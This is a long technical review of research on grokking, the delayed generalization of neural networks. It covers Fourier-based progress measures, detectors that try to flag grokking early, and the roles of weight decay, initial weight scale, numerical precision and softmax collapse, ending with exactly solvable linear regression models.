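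In the network trained without weight decay, the scores fell into two groups. The researchers then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest-scoring neurons, accuracy on the falsely labelled examples declined, while accuracy on the test set and the correctly labelled examples stayed high. When they started with the highest-scoring neurons, test accuracy declined, and the network kept giving the false labels for longer. General damage to the network can't alone explain these results, because each order of removal damaged one ability and spared the other.

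The two groups of neurons are harder to separate by loss than by accuracy. Without weight decay, removing the low-scoring neurons can raise the test loss even though test accuracy stays high, because these neurons also cancel small errors in the sums that the wave-like neurons produce.

#### How regularization removes the false answers

Weight decay and dropout both reduced the number of low-scoring neurons and increased the number of wave-like ones. Doshi and colleagues explain the effect of dropout by redundancy. The general solution needs about 49 frequencies, so in a network of 500 neurons several can share each frequency, and losing one neuron does little harm. Stored answers lack this redundancy, so dropout disrupts them more.

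Batch normalization rescales each neuron's output using statistics of the current batch. With it, the low-scoring neurons remained, but the network learned to give their outputs less weight.

With regularization, the network first reached high accuracy on both the training and test sets, fitting even the false training labels. Later it stopped reproducing the false labels, and training accuracy fell suddenly from 100% to the share of labels that were correct. Test accuracy was therefore already high while the network still had the false labels memorized.

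These results depend on the loss function, architecture and network width. With cross-entropy, the usual loss in grokking experiments, networks needed far more regularization, and inversion occurred only within a narrow band of weight decay. One-layer transformers and three-layer MLPs reached full inversion only with weight decay, and dropout mostly stopped them from fitting the data at all. With plenty of data, the 500-neuron network ignored some false labels even without regularization, but a network ten times as wide did not. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to the wider network's greater capacity to memorize.

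False labels also force a network to memorize in order to fit its training set. The experiments show that one network can hold memorized answers and a rule in largely separate neurons, but they don't show how much a network memorizes when every label is correct and the rule alone would be enough.

### Removing frequencies from the outputs

Nanda and colleagues left the labels alone and worked from a detailed analysis of the finished network. In the running example, addition modulo 113, it places each number on several circles and adds by rotation. Its raw score for a candidate answer *c* is approximately

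score(*c*) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

where α_k is the strength of frequency *k*. Every cosine reaches its maximum when *c* is the correct sum. The network in their main run uses five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One frequency would not clearly separate the right answer from wrong answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost the maximum of 1. At frequency 35, the same answer gets −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

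Two measures follow from this. Both start from the network as it was at some point during training.

1. Compute the 113 raw scores for each of the 12,769 possible pairs.
2. For each candidate answer, arrange its scores in a grid with *a* along one side and *b* along the other, and apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform.
3. For the restricted loss, keep the constant term and the terms for the sum *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies, and set everything else to zero. For the excluded loss, do the reverse and remove only the key frequencies.
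4. Turn the result back into scores and compute the loss. The excluded loss uses the training examples only.

The restricted loss measures how well the network would do using only the part that ends up computing the sum. The excluded loss measures how well it fits the training set without that part. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing the five that make up this part leaves them mostly intact, but a network that relies on the rule should then fail on the training examples.

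In fully trained networks from four other random seeds, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, well above the 4.7 of uniform guessing, while removing everything else lowered the loss.

#### Three phases

In the main run, the measures divide the time up to epoch 14,000 into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
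| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the ordinary curves hardly change for 8,000 epochs. The rising excluded loss indicates that the network relies less on stored answers and more on the key frequencies to fit its training set. The falling restricted loss indicates that those frequencies alone would already give better predictions. The sum of the squared weights also falls, which suggests that weight decay drives the change.

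The test loss stays high because the network's scores are the sum of both parts, and the memorized part adds large errors on unseen pairs. In the cleanup phase, the weights shrink sharply and these errors disappear. The sudden rise in test accuracy therefore comes at the end of a gradual change inside the network.

#### Frequencies known only afterwards

Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies by their large coefficients in the finished network's output weights. These frequencies differ between seeds, and the four other runs used only three or four each. Researchers can therefore use the measures to describe a run after it has ended, but not to detect grokking in progress. A run that never generalizes may have no key frequencies, in which case researchers can't compute the same measures for comparison.

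Choosing the frequencies after training also biases the result. Frequencies that are weak at the start and strong at the end must grow at some point, so their growth is expected. The timing is informative, because they grew before the jump in test accuracy and could instead have grown only during it.

Nanda and colleagues mention a version that avoids this choice by computing the excluded loss separately for each frequency and taking the highest value, which is feasible because a modulus of 113 allows only 56 distinct frequencies. The plots were broadly similar, and this version also works on runs that fail to generalize. In one such run, trained without weight decay, the excluded loss did not rise. This is a useful negative control, although the published plot shows a single seed.

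Even this version requires the researcher to know that the solution consists of waves, just as the attention progress measure for moving sums requires knowing the correct attention pattern. Nanda and colleagues add that their measures can't be used to predict when the jump will happen, because they give no threshold at which it occurs.

### Detecting grokking early

Several later measures do not require a Fourier analysis of the solution. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, propose the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, such as 5 and 6. They report that this distance changes almost exactly as the test loss does, so researchers can use it to follow grokking without test data, but not to predict it in advance.

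It is also unclear what the distance measures. Weight decay shrinks the embeddings, and this alone brings them closer together. In the running example, consecutive numbers don't need to be neighbours, since at frequency 52 they lie 166° apart on their circle. Dividing the distance by the average embedding length would show whether anything besides shrinkage reduces it.

#### Clusters of held-out examples

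Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, claims a real lead. The measure uses the network's internal vectors just before the output layer. It groups held-out examples by their correct answer, finds the centre of each group, and computes

ILDR = (mean squared distance between group centres) / (mean squared distance of examples from their own centre)

A high ratio means inputs with the same answer lie close together and far from inputs with different answers. Golwala raises a flag when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at update 3,000, and dates grokking to the first checkpoint with more than 95% held-out accuracy.

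In all eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, trained on 30% of the table, the flag came before grokking, by 500 to 1,300 updates and by 950 on average. Grokking occurred between updates 4,200 and 5,900. A rival flag, raised when the total size of the weights fell by a quarter, came an average of 450 updates after grokking. It would have come sooner if it had been set for a 10% fall, so the comparison depends on the thresholds, all of which Golwala chose on a single seed.

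The threshold used to date grokking also matters, because accuracy starts to rise well before it reaches 95%. In a separate test with five seeds, held-out accuracy 200 updates after the flag was 7% in one run, 32–37% in three and 99% in the last. Someone watching the ordinary accuracy curve might have noticed the change at about the same time as the flag.

Golwala argues that memorization can't inflate the ratio because it uses only held-out examples. But multiplication, like addition, gives the same answer in either order, and some held-out pairs are reversed copies of training pairs. A network that has memorized unordered pairs could place these copies near other examples with the same answer. Scoring only the held-out pairs whose reverse is not in the training set would remove this doubt. Division doesn't have this problem, and the flag came 2,900 updates early there, but that result is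 from one seed.

With more training data, the flag no longer came before grokking. It came 500 updates after grokking when 40% of the table was used for training, and at the same time as grokking when 50% was used. Golwala attributes this to the network forming its clusters and generalizing almost simultaneously. The design also limits what these runs can show, because no flag can come before the baseline at about update 3,000, which is when both networks grokked.

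Golwala also changed the training settings when the flag appeared. Raising the learning rate or the weight decay brought grokking forward slightly, from update 5,567 on average to about 5,000. Cutting the weight decay to a tenth delayed it to 16,267. Golwala takes this as evidence that the ratio tracks a condition for generalization. But weight decay affects the timing of grokking in any case, and Golwala did not make the same changes at other times, so the experiment can't show that changes made at the flag have a different effect.

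#### Runs that never generalize

Every run in Golwala's main test generalized, so the test can't measure a false-alarm rate. That rate matters because many runs can fail to generalize. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) started with 1,000 runs of one task with different seeds. Of these, 177 ended with a test accuracy of at least 95%, and 105 of those also had a long plateau followed by a concentrated rise. A detector that flagged all 177 successes and 10% of the other runs would raise about 82 false alarms, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong.

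*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tests its detector on new seeds, with 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not. Among the grokking runs that set off an alarm, the lead was 574 updates, with bounds from 226 updates after grokking to 2,426 before it. The signal also rose in one of the runs that did not grok. The detector therefore requires a sustained rise relative to the run's own baseline, which suppresses some false alarms but shortens the warning. Five grokking runs are too few to estimate either effect reliably.

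A signal may also rise or look orderly just because training has run for a long time. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) controls for this when it analyses the main directions in which the weights move. It compares runs with and without weight decay, and compares the weights' actual paths to random walks with steps of the same length. The second comparison is necessary because even a random walk covers most of its distance along a few main directions.

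### Whether memorization has to finish first

In the running example, the network fits its training set by epoch 1,400, and the restricted loss begins to fall only after that. If this order were necessary, every network would have to fit its training set before it could learn the rule.

The results with random suffixes are evidence against this. Validation accuracy on the alignment task began to rise while the networks were still memorizing suffixes, and with larger training sets the networks got the tables largely right before the suffixes. From this, So and colleagues conclude that generalization emerges while example-specific fitting is still incomplete. Suffix memorization is only a proxy for memorization of the tables, but the table results support the same conclusion, since validation accuracy passed its lower thresholds before the networks had fully fitted the training set.

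Even on modular addition, the boundary between phases at epoch 1,400 is less sharp than their names suggest. In the four other seeds, Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings and output weights were already slowly concentrating on fewer frequencies during the memorization phase. When at least 60% of the addition table was used for training, test loss fell together with training loss from the start.

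Generalization can start before memorization is complete, and the false-label experiments show that test accuracy can be high while memorization persists. With small training sets, a network typically finishes memorizing long before generalization becomes visible, because it can store every answer quickly but needs thousands of updates to learn the rule. How long it takes to learn the rule also depends on weight decay and the initial weights.

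## Changing weight decay, initial weights and numerical precision

Weight decay, the initial weights and numerical precision each feature in a different explanation of grokking. Each explanation predicts what should happen when an experimenter changes the relevant setting but not the training data.

### Removing weight decay

Nanda and colleagues argue that weight decay moves a network from memorizing answers to using the rule, because the rule requires smaller weights. If so, a network trained without weight decay should memorize and never generalize, unless another regularizer has the same effect.

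On addition modulo 113, the one run they show without weight decay did not grok. They then tried two replacements, with three seeds per setting:

- Dropout acted on the MLP neurons with a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. All three seeds grokked at 0.2 and at 0.5.
- An L1 penalty added the absolute values of the weights to the loss, multiplied by 1, 10 or 100. No run grokked.

The dropout runs show that grokking does not require weight decay, even in this setup. These networks seemed to take much longer to grok, and their embeddings were spread over many more frequencies than those of networks trained with weight decay.

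Nanda and colleagues speculate that dropout and weight decay both favour spreading a computation over many neurons, which the rotation method requires, while L1 favours using few. The L1 runs may have failed for a simpler reason, which is that the penalty was too strong for the network to learn anything. Uniform guessing has a loss of 4.7, and the network has over 200,000 weights. If the penalty is a plain sum of the absolute weights, then even at a strength of 1 it exceeds that loss once the sum passes 4.7. Only runs with much weaker penalties could show whether L1 regularization itself prevents grokking.

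From these runs, they conclude that some form of regularization is necessary. However, Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, reports that a two-layer network without bias terms grokked under full-batch gradient descent with no explicit regularization. Regularization and adaptive optimizers such as Adam reduced the number of epochs and the share of the table that the network needed. Gromov also derived weights that solve modular addition perfectly, and found that training arrives at approximately these weights with or without regularization.

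Adam may itself favour some solutions over others, so a run with Adam and no weight decay could still have a hidden regularizer. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) analyses the same kind of network and adds a tiny penalty on the largest weight to imitate such a bias. Adam's bias can't explain Gromov's runs, which used plain gradient descent.

Weight decay is not sufficient either, since networks trained with it on 5% or 10% of the table for modulus 401 never generalized. Gu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that minimizing the weight decay term only spaces the embeddings evenly, and that the positions of the training pairs in the table limit test accuracy. By their argument, accuracy can reach 100% only if every test pair is within a certain number of cells of a training pair. This assumes that neighboring numbers such as 5 and 6 are close, but the network's inputs do not encode that closeness,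 so the failed runs are stronger evidence than the theory.

### Strengthening weight decay

If weight decay drives generalization, stronger decay should make it happen sooner. Nanda and colleagues say that it does, both in the text and in the caption of the figure comparing decay settings of 0.3 and 3. But the sentence in the text that makes this claim also gives average times that show the reverse: about 3,000 epochs at 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at 1, and 20,000 at 3.

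The most likely explanation is that the first and last numbers are swapped. Multiplying each delay by its weight decay strength would then give 6,000, 5,000–10,000 and 9,000, which is consistent with a delay inversely proportional to the strength. With the numbers as printed, the products range from 900 to 60,000.

A replication in *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) supports this reading. It trained the same transformer on 30% of the same table with many weight decay strengths. Some seeds consistently took longer than others, but for each seed the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the decay strength over roughly two orders of magnitude.

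### Enlarging the initial weights

Liu and colleagues explain this relationship by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. They trained networks at different fixed norms, rescaling the weights after each update to keep the norm constant, and compared the final losses. Training loss was high at small norms and near zero at all larger ones, giving an L-shaped curve. Test loss was lowest at an intermediate norm, *w*_c, and higher on both sides, giving a U-shaped curve.

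Grokking then follows in three steps.

1. A network starts with a norm *w*₀ well above *w*_c. Many solutions there fit the training set, and the network quickly finds one that generalizes badly.
2. Since the training loss is almost zero, its gradient hardly moves the weights any more, and weight decay becomes the main influence.
3. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the norm after *t* updates is about *w*₀ e^(−ηλ*t*). It reaches *w*_c after

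*t* ≈ ln(*w*₀ / *w*_c) / (ηλ)

Larger initial weights should therefore delay generalization, and small ones should remove the delay. Liu and colleagues first tested this on a small network trained to imitate another network of the same shape from 100 examples. When they doubled the standard initial weights, the network failed to generalize without weight decay, generalized late with a decay of 0.03, and generalized sooner with a decay of 1. It generalized quickly at every decay strength when they halved the initial weights instead.

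They then produced late generalization on three ordinary machine-learning tasks by enlarging the initial weights and using small training sets:

| Task | Training examples | Initial weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 | Enlarged (ninefold in one set of runs) | Test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted the training set |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDb) | 1,000 | 6 times standard | Overfitting within about 100 updates, generalization from about 1,000 |
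| Molecular polarizability (QM9) | 200 | 3 times standard | Test loss dropped sharply around update 10,000 |

The review result is weaker than it looks in the table. The improvement was less sharp than on MNIST, and the comparison run with standard weights also had no weight decay, so two settings changed at once. On the molecules, neither run used weight decay, so by the formula, the network with enlarged weights should never have generalized. Liu and colleagues infer some implicit regularization but do not identify it.

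Large initial weights are not sufficient for grokking. When trained on the full set of reviews, a network with large initial weights had training and test curves of similar shape, so it no longer fit the training set while failing on the test set.

Grokking does not require large initial weights, because transformers grok modular addition from ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that such a network starts with a poor representation of the numbers and needs large weights to fit its training set, but that smaller weights are enough once it has a good representation. In their run, the weight norm rose while the network memorized and fell below its starting value when the network generalized.

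In one experiment, researchers started a transformer at 0.8 times the standard weight norm and held the norm there. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together, so the grokking delay nearly disappeared. The intervention shows that changes in the norm matter on this task, but not why, because fixing the norm both keeps the weights small and stops the network from lowering its loss by scaling up all its weights.

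### Lazy and rich training

Enlarging the weights also enlarges the network's outputs, and those may cause the delay. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues develop this idea in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. Their starting point is that a network's output *f* changes almost linearly when its weights *w* stay close to their initial values *w*₀:

*f*(*x*, *w*) ≈ *f*(*x*, *w*₀) + ∇*f*(*x*, *w*₀) · (*w* − *w*₀)

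In lazy training, the gradient ∇*f*(*x*, *w*₀) acts as a fixed list of features for input *x*, and training only adjusts how much each feature counts. In rich training, the weights move far enough for the features themselves to change.

Experimenters can control how much a network's features change before it fits its training set by multiplying the network's output by a parameter α. The weights then need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in the output, so with a large α the network can fit its training set before its features have changed much. If the initial features are poorly suited to the task, test performance stays poor until the features, which change more slowly, improve.

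This account predicts that raising α lengthens the delay even when the initial weights stay the same. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues confirmed this in a two-layer network that learned a polynomial with plain gradient descent and squared error. The network grokked without weight decay, so a slow pull towards small weights can't have caused the delay. Under this account, grokking also requires a training set large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but small enough for training and test loss to separate.

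Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved a related theorem in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by *c* multiplies the output by a fixed power of *c*. Suppose the initial weights are α times a fixed set of weights, with α large, and weight decay λ is small. In continuous time, the network stays close to the lazy solution until just before

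*t* = (ln α) / λ

Shortly afterwards, the network approaches a different kind of solution. In regression, this solution has small weights, and in classification, it separates the classes by a wide margin relative to the size of its weights. The timing matches the formula from *Omnigrok*, because weights that start at scale α and shrink by a factor of e^(−λ*t*) reach scale 1 at that moment. Grokking occurs if the lazy solution generalizes badly and the later one generalizes well.

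The theorem and the polynomial experiment show that a lazy start can be enough for grokking when the task and the training set also meet these conditions, but not that every case of grokking begins this way. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that this account does not explain why the usual grokking tasks would lead to lazy training, or why deeper networks and networks trained with cross-entropy often need weight decay to leave the lazy regime.

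### Spikes in the loss

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) describe runs with adaptive optimizers such as Adam in which the training loss, already very low, repeatedly spikes and recovers. They call these events slingshots. In their runs without weight decay, generalization tended to occur alongside slingshots, so they proposed that the spikes help the network leave its memorized solution.

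Nanda and colleagues found that many of their one-layer transformers grokked without slingshots, so slingshots are not necessary for grokking when the training includes weight decay or another regularizer. Their two-layer transformers had pronounced slingshots, which complicated the analysis of grokking in those runs.

Calculating the loss with lower precision also caused slingshots in a one-layer transformer. Many small gradients were rounded to zero, which increased the differences in scale between gradients. Such differences can make Adam unstable, since its step sizes depend on past gradients. This suggests that rounding affects training on these tasks.

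### How rounding can stop training

In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, but on a computer it can. Prieto and colleagues call the cause softmax collapse. For scores *z*, the softmax gives

probability of answer *c* = e^(*z*_c) / Σ_k e^(*z*_k)

The common number format float32 stores 24 binary digits, so adding anything smaller than 2⁻²³ (about 0.00000012) to 1 gives exactly 1. The same rounding happens in the softmax when the correct answer's score is more than about 16 above each of the others, because e^(−16) is about 0.00000011. The sum then equals the correct answer's term, so the calculated probability is 1 and the loss is 0.

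The gradient for the correct answer's score is its probability minus 1, so the gradient also becomes zero. The gradients for wrong answers remain but are tiny. To test whether losing the correct-answer gradient is enough to stop learning, Prieto and colleagues artificially set it to zero, and generalization stopped in much the same way.

#### Changing the number format

If rounding stops generalization, the stopping point should depend on the number format. By the same calculation, collapse requires a lead of about 7 in float16, which has 11 binary digits, and about 36 in float64, which has 53.

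Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on addition modulo 113, using full-batch training and no regularization. When trained on 40% of the addition table, the networks never improved on the test set, even in float64. With more data they began to generalize, then stopped when the softmax collapsed on a large fraction of the training examples. This happened earliest in float16, later in float32 and latest in float64, and test accuracy rose higher the later it happened.

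This comparison is the clearest evidence for the role of rounding because the data, network and loss formula stay the same. It also shows that a network can overfit for an entire run because of how the computer stores numbers, and that training longer might not help.

#### Replacing the softmax

More precision only postpones the collapse. As a more lasting fix, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

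*s*(*z*) = *z* + 1 if *z* ≥ 0, and 1 / (1 − *z*) if *z* < 0

StableMax computes each answer's probability as its value of *s* divided by the sum over all answers. For two answers with scores of 20 and −20, the softmax terms differ by a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the smaller term is lost to rounding when they are added, even in float64. The StableMax terms are 21 and 1/21, which differ by a factor of only 441.

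With StableMax and no regularization, the networks grokked on several common tasks, including modular addition with 40% of the table used for training. The weight norm increased substantially in these runs, so grokking does not require a falling norm, contrary to a strict reading of the *Omnigrok* explanation.

StableMax changes the loss as well as the rounding, so it is a less specific test of rounding than the switch to float64. The networks trained with StableMax also still generalized late. Softmax collapse can explain why some networks never generalize, but the delay in these runs must have another cause.

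#### Removing growth along the weights

Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to how networks lower their loss after reaching 100% training accuracy. Multiplying all scores by the same number above 1 makes the network more confident without changing any answer. In a homogeneous network, enlarging all the weights has this effect. The researchers call lowering the loss this way naïve loss minimization.

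After the networks had fitted their training sets, their updates quickly became more aligned with the direction that makes existing answers more confident. The cosine similarity was up to 0.9 in the output layers, so most of the change in those layers was increasing confidence. This also enlarged the scores, which eventually led to softmax collapse.

Their second fix, an optimizer called ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that lies along the current weights:

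∇_⊥*L* = ∇*L* − ((*w* · ∇*L*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*

The rest of the gradient still lowers the loss if it isn't zero and the step is small enough. With this change, a transformer on subtraction modulo 113 and an MLP on addition modulo 113 generalized without first overfitting. A version based on plain gradient descent without weight decay reached 100% test accuracy within 400 updates.

⊥Grad resembles the fixed-norm experiment of Liu and colleagues. Rescaling the weights after each update undoes most movement in the direction of the weight vector, while ⊥Grad removes that movement before the update. Both interventions nearly or completely eliminated the delay. Together with the StableMax runs, these results suggest that stopping the network from merely scaling up its outputs matters more than reaching a particular norm.

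But another explanation remains possible. As weights grow, an update of the same size changes them by a smaller fraction, so learning slows in relative terms. ⊥Grad also limits this growth. Prieto and colleagues mention the effective learning rate as a possible reason grokking is sudden, but leave it to future work. An experimenter could separate the two effects by letting the weights grow while raising the learning rate to keep the relative step size constant.

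The delay also depends on how easily the network can memorize. The usual input for modular addition gives each number its own position in a list of 113 values. When Prieto and colleagues replaced this with a random list of 14 zeros and ones for each number, training and test accuracy rose together without regularization. Modular addition therefore does not produce a delay by itself.

### Reconciling the runs without weight decay

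Rounding errors can explain several results that seemed to conflict. Nanda and colleagues trained with cross-entropy on a small share of the table, conditions that make softmax collapse come early. Weight decay prevents the collapse by pulling the weights back along the direction in which they would otherwise grow. At first, greater confidence reduces the loss more than larger weights increase the penalty, so the network still overfits before it generalizes.

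The studies that found grokking without regularization in shallow networks mostly used squared error, which sets a target value for each output. Beyond that value, larger outputs increase the loss, so the network can't keep reducing the loss by scaling them up. The runs of Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues fit this pattern, and Prieto and colleagues include Gromov's study among those that used squared error.

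Power and colleagues' division run is harder to explain, because it grokked with cross-entropy and no weight decay. It trained on half of the table, and collapse comes later with more data. Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots may sometimes prevent a full collapse, which could let the network keep learning. Recording the share of training examples with a loss of exactly zero on the division task would test this, by showing whether the share falls after each loss spike.

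However, softmax collapse doesn't explain every failure to generalize. With squared error and no regularization, networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the settings where shallow ones did. These networks are not trained with a softmax, so depth must matter for some other reason.

### A proposed law for the length of the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, return to weight decay and try to predict the length of the delay. Let *V*_mem be the squared weight norm when training accuracy first reaches 99%, and *V*_post the squared norm after generalization. Their law is

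delay ∝ (1/γ) × ln(*V*_mem / *V*_post)

where γ is the fraction by which the squared norm shrinks per update. They treat the delay as the time that weight decay needs to shrink a large memorizing solution to the size of a general one. Their proof assumes that test loss stays high as long as the norm is above its final value, so it does not establish that shrinking causes generalization.

The law makes the formula from *Omnigrok* more exact. Truong and colleagues tested the law in 293 runs, most of which used AdamW to train a one-layer transformer on half of a modular-addition table.

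#### Weight decay and learning rate

For modulus 97, with ten seeds per setting, the results were:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean update at which they grokked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 20 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

Between 0.1 and 1, stronger weight decay made grokking happen earlier, as predicted. Truong and colleagues attribute the failures at 0.001 and 0.01 to the lack of a gap between the two norms. But these runs never generalized, so their final norm doesn't show how large the norm of a generalizing solution would be. The runs also ended after 15,000 updates. If the delay at 0.01 is ten times the delay at 0.1, the networks would have needed more than 100,000 updates.

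Weight decay values of 2 and 5 were too strong for networks to build up a large memorizing solution. Strong decay can therefore delay or prevent generalization, so the inverse relationship holds only within a range.

Changing the learning rate tests the same formula. If nothing else changed, a learning rate 20 times lower should make grokking take 20 times as long. In the experiment, it took about 119 times as long (100,350 updates instead of 840), so the learning rate alone does not predict the delay well. Truong and colleagues suggest that the norm at memorization also depends on the learning rate, which might account for part of the difference.

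#### Norms across different tasks

The norms provide a more direct test. Over seven moduli from 53 to 127, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. The predictions matched the size of the effect less well. The average measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585 updates, a factor of 3.6, while the predicted delay fell from 1,679 to 1,004, a factor of 1.7.

The predictions also depend on an inconsistent shrinkage rate. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1, weight decay alone shrinks the weights by 0.1% per update, and so their squared norm by about 0.2%. Truong and colleagues measured about 0.14%, compared it with 0.1% and concluded that AdamW speeds up the shrinkage. The measured rate is actually slower than the correct 0.2%, as one would expect if the gradient partly rebuilds the weights.

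For modulus 97, the squared norm fell from 4,297 to 307, and the natural logarithm of the ratio is 2.64. The measured rate would give a delay of about 1,800 updates. The published prediction of 1,322 matches a rate of 0.2% per update instead, although the paper reports using the measured rate. The actual delay was 950 updates.

Multiplication modulo 97 is a harder test of the law. The logarithm of the norm ratio was 3.20, about 21% more than for addition, but the delay was 3,320 updates, or 3.5 times as long. Truong and colleagues count this as a success, but the ratio explains only a small part of the difference in delay.

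They also ran 15 networks on sparse parities, the task in which the label depends on a few hidden input positions. Training and test accuracy rose together, and the weights were larger at the end than when the networks first fitted the training set. This agrees with the claim that a delay requires a fall in the weight norm, but it can't test the predicted length of a delay because none occurred.

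#### Predicting a run in advance

Truong and colleagues used the law to predict the delay from the norm's behaviour shortly after memorization. Over 60 seeds with the same settings, the average error was 34.6%, and 57 of the predictions were too long. The actual delays had a standard deviation of only about 19% of their mean, so always guessing the mean would have been more accurate, though that requires earlier runs with the same settings.

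The law describes the usual effect of moderate weight decay, which the *Omnigrok* experiments also found. But it doesn't reliably predict how the delay changes between tasks or learning rates, and it doesn't apply to grokking without weight decay.

### Verdicts on the explanations

In the table, a condition is necessary if grokking never occurs without it, and sufficient if it always produces grokking.

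| Proposed explanation | Decisive runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Gromov found grokking without it; networks with too little data failed despite it | Neither |
| Any explicit regularization | StableMax networks grokked without it; networks with too little data failed despite weight decay | Neither |
| Enlarged initial weights | Transformers grok from ordinary weights; doubled weights without decay led to no generalization | Neither |
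| A falling weight norm | The norm rose in the StableMax runs; very strong decay shrank the weights without producing grokking | Neither |
| A lazy start | Raising α produced a delay in a two-layer network, given a suitable task and training set | Not sufficient alone; necessity unsettled |
| Slingshots | One-layer transformers grokked without them | Not necessary; sufficiency unsettled |
| Softmax collapse | Higher precision postponed the end of learning; a delay remained with StableMax | Not necessary for the delay; can prevent generalization |
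| Scaling up existing answers | ⊥Grad removed the delay, but may also have changed the effective learning rate | Unsettled |
| The norm-separation law | Predictions followed the trend across moduli but missed the longer delay for multiplication | Unsettled as a law for runs with weight decay |

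## Models simple enough to solve exactly

Most of these explanations concern networks whose training is too complicated to calculate, but researchers can derive a linear model's training and test loss at every update. A linear model only multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results, so it can't build new features. If it also starts to generalize only long after fitting its training set, a delay alone is not evidence that a network has learned features or discovered a rule.

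### Linear regression

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai derived such a delay for linear regression in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023). A fixed "teacher" outputs a weighted sum of each input's *d* coordinates, which are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A "student" of the same form learns the weights from *N* examples by full-batch gradient descent on squared error, without weight decay in the basic case.

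The delay arises because a finite sample of inputs varies more along some directions than along others. Let ν be the average squared component of the training inputs along a given direction, and *q* the squared error in the student's initial weights along that direction.

1. The gradient along each direction is proportional to ν. With learning rate η, the squared error after *t* updates is about *q* e^(−4ηνt).
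2. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so the test loss is the sum of *q* e^(−4ηνt) over all directions.
3. The training loss is the sum of ν*q* e^(−4ηνt). The extra ν appears because an error matters less to the training set where the training inputs hardly vary.

Directions with a small ν therefore keep their errors longest and contribute least to the training loss. How small ν can be depends on the ratio *r* = *d*/*N*. In large samples, ν lies between (1 − √*r*)² and (1 + √*r*)², which is 0.47 to 1.73 for *r* = 0.1 but 0.0026 to 3.80 for *r* = 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the sample misses some directions entirely, and the test loss never falls below (1 − 1/*r*) times its initial value.

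Late in training, the test loss is about 1/(1 − √*r*)² times the training loss. Both shrink by a factor of e^(−4η(1−√*r*)²) per update, so the test loss reaches a given low value later than the training loss by

delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √*r*)) / (2η(1 − √*r*)²)

The delay grows without limit as *r* approaches 1 from below. At *r* = 1, the interpolation threshold, the model has just enough weights to fit any set of training answers exactly.

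### How an accuracy threshold creates a jump

Regression has no right or wrong answers, so Levi and colleagues adopt a convention from *Omnigrok* and count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. The errors follow a normal distribution whose variance is the loss *L*, which gives

accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2*L*))

where erf is the error function. Accuracy reaches about 95% when the loss falls to ε/4.

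Take 1,000 coordinates, 1,111 examples (*r* = 0.9), a learning rate of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.001. The equations for large samples then give approximately these values:

| Update | Training loss | Training accuracy | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 1 | 2.5% |
| 420 | 0.004 | 37% | 0.1 | 8% |
| 2,400 | 0.00025 | 95% | 0.022 | 17% |
| 4,500 | 0.00008 | Over 99.9% | 0.01 | 25% |
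| 14,700 | 0.000005 | 100% | 0.001 | 68% |
| 22,900 | 0.000001 | 100% | 0.00025 | 95% |

The delay is about 20,500 updates. With 10,000 examples instead of 1,111, it would be about 24.

On the logarithmic time axis common in grokking plots, test accuracy stays low for thousands of updates and then rises sharply. The test loss has no such turning point, and the student's behaviour does not change when the loss crosses the threshold. Levi and colleagues therefore call grokking in this setting an artefact of the definition of accuracy.

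The threshold also affects the length of the delay. For the same run, a threshold of 0.1 gives a delay of about 2,000 updates, and a threshold of 0.00001 gives about 38,000. The formula above gives the limit as the threshold approaches zero, which is 56,000. However, the lag between the two losses does not depend on the threshold. At update 4,500, the test loss is over 100 times the training loss.

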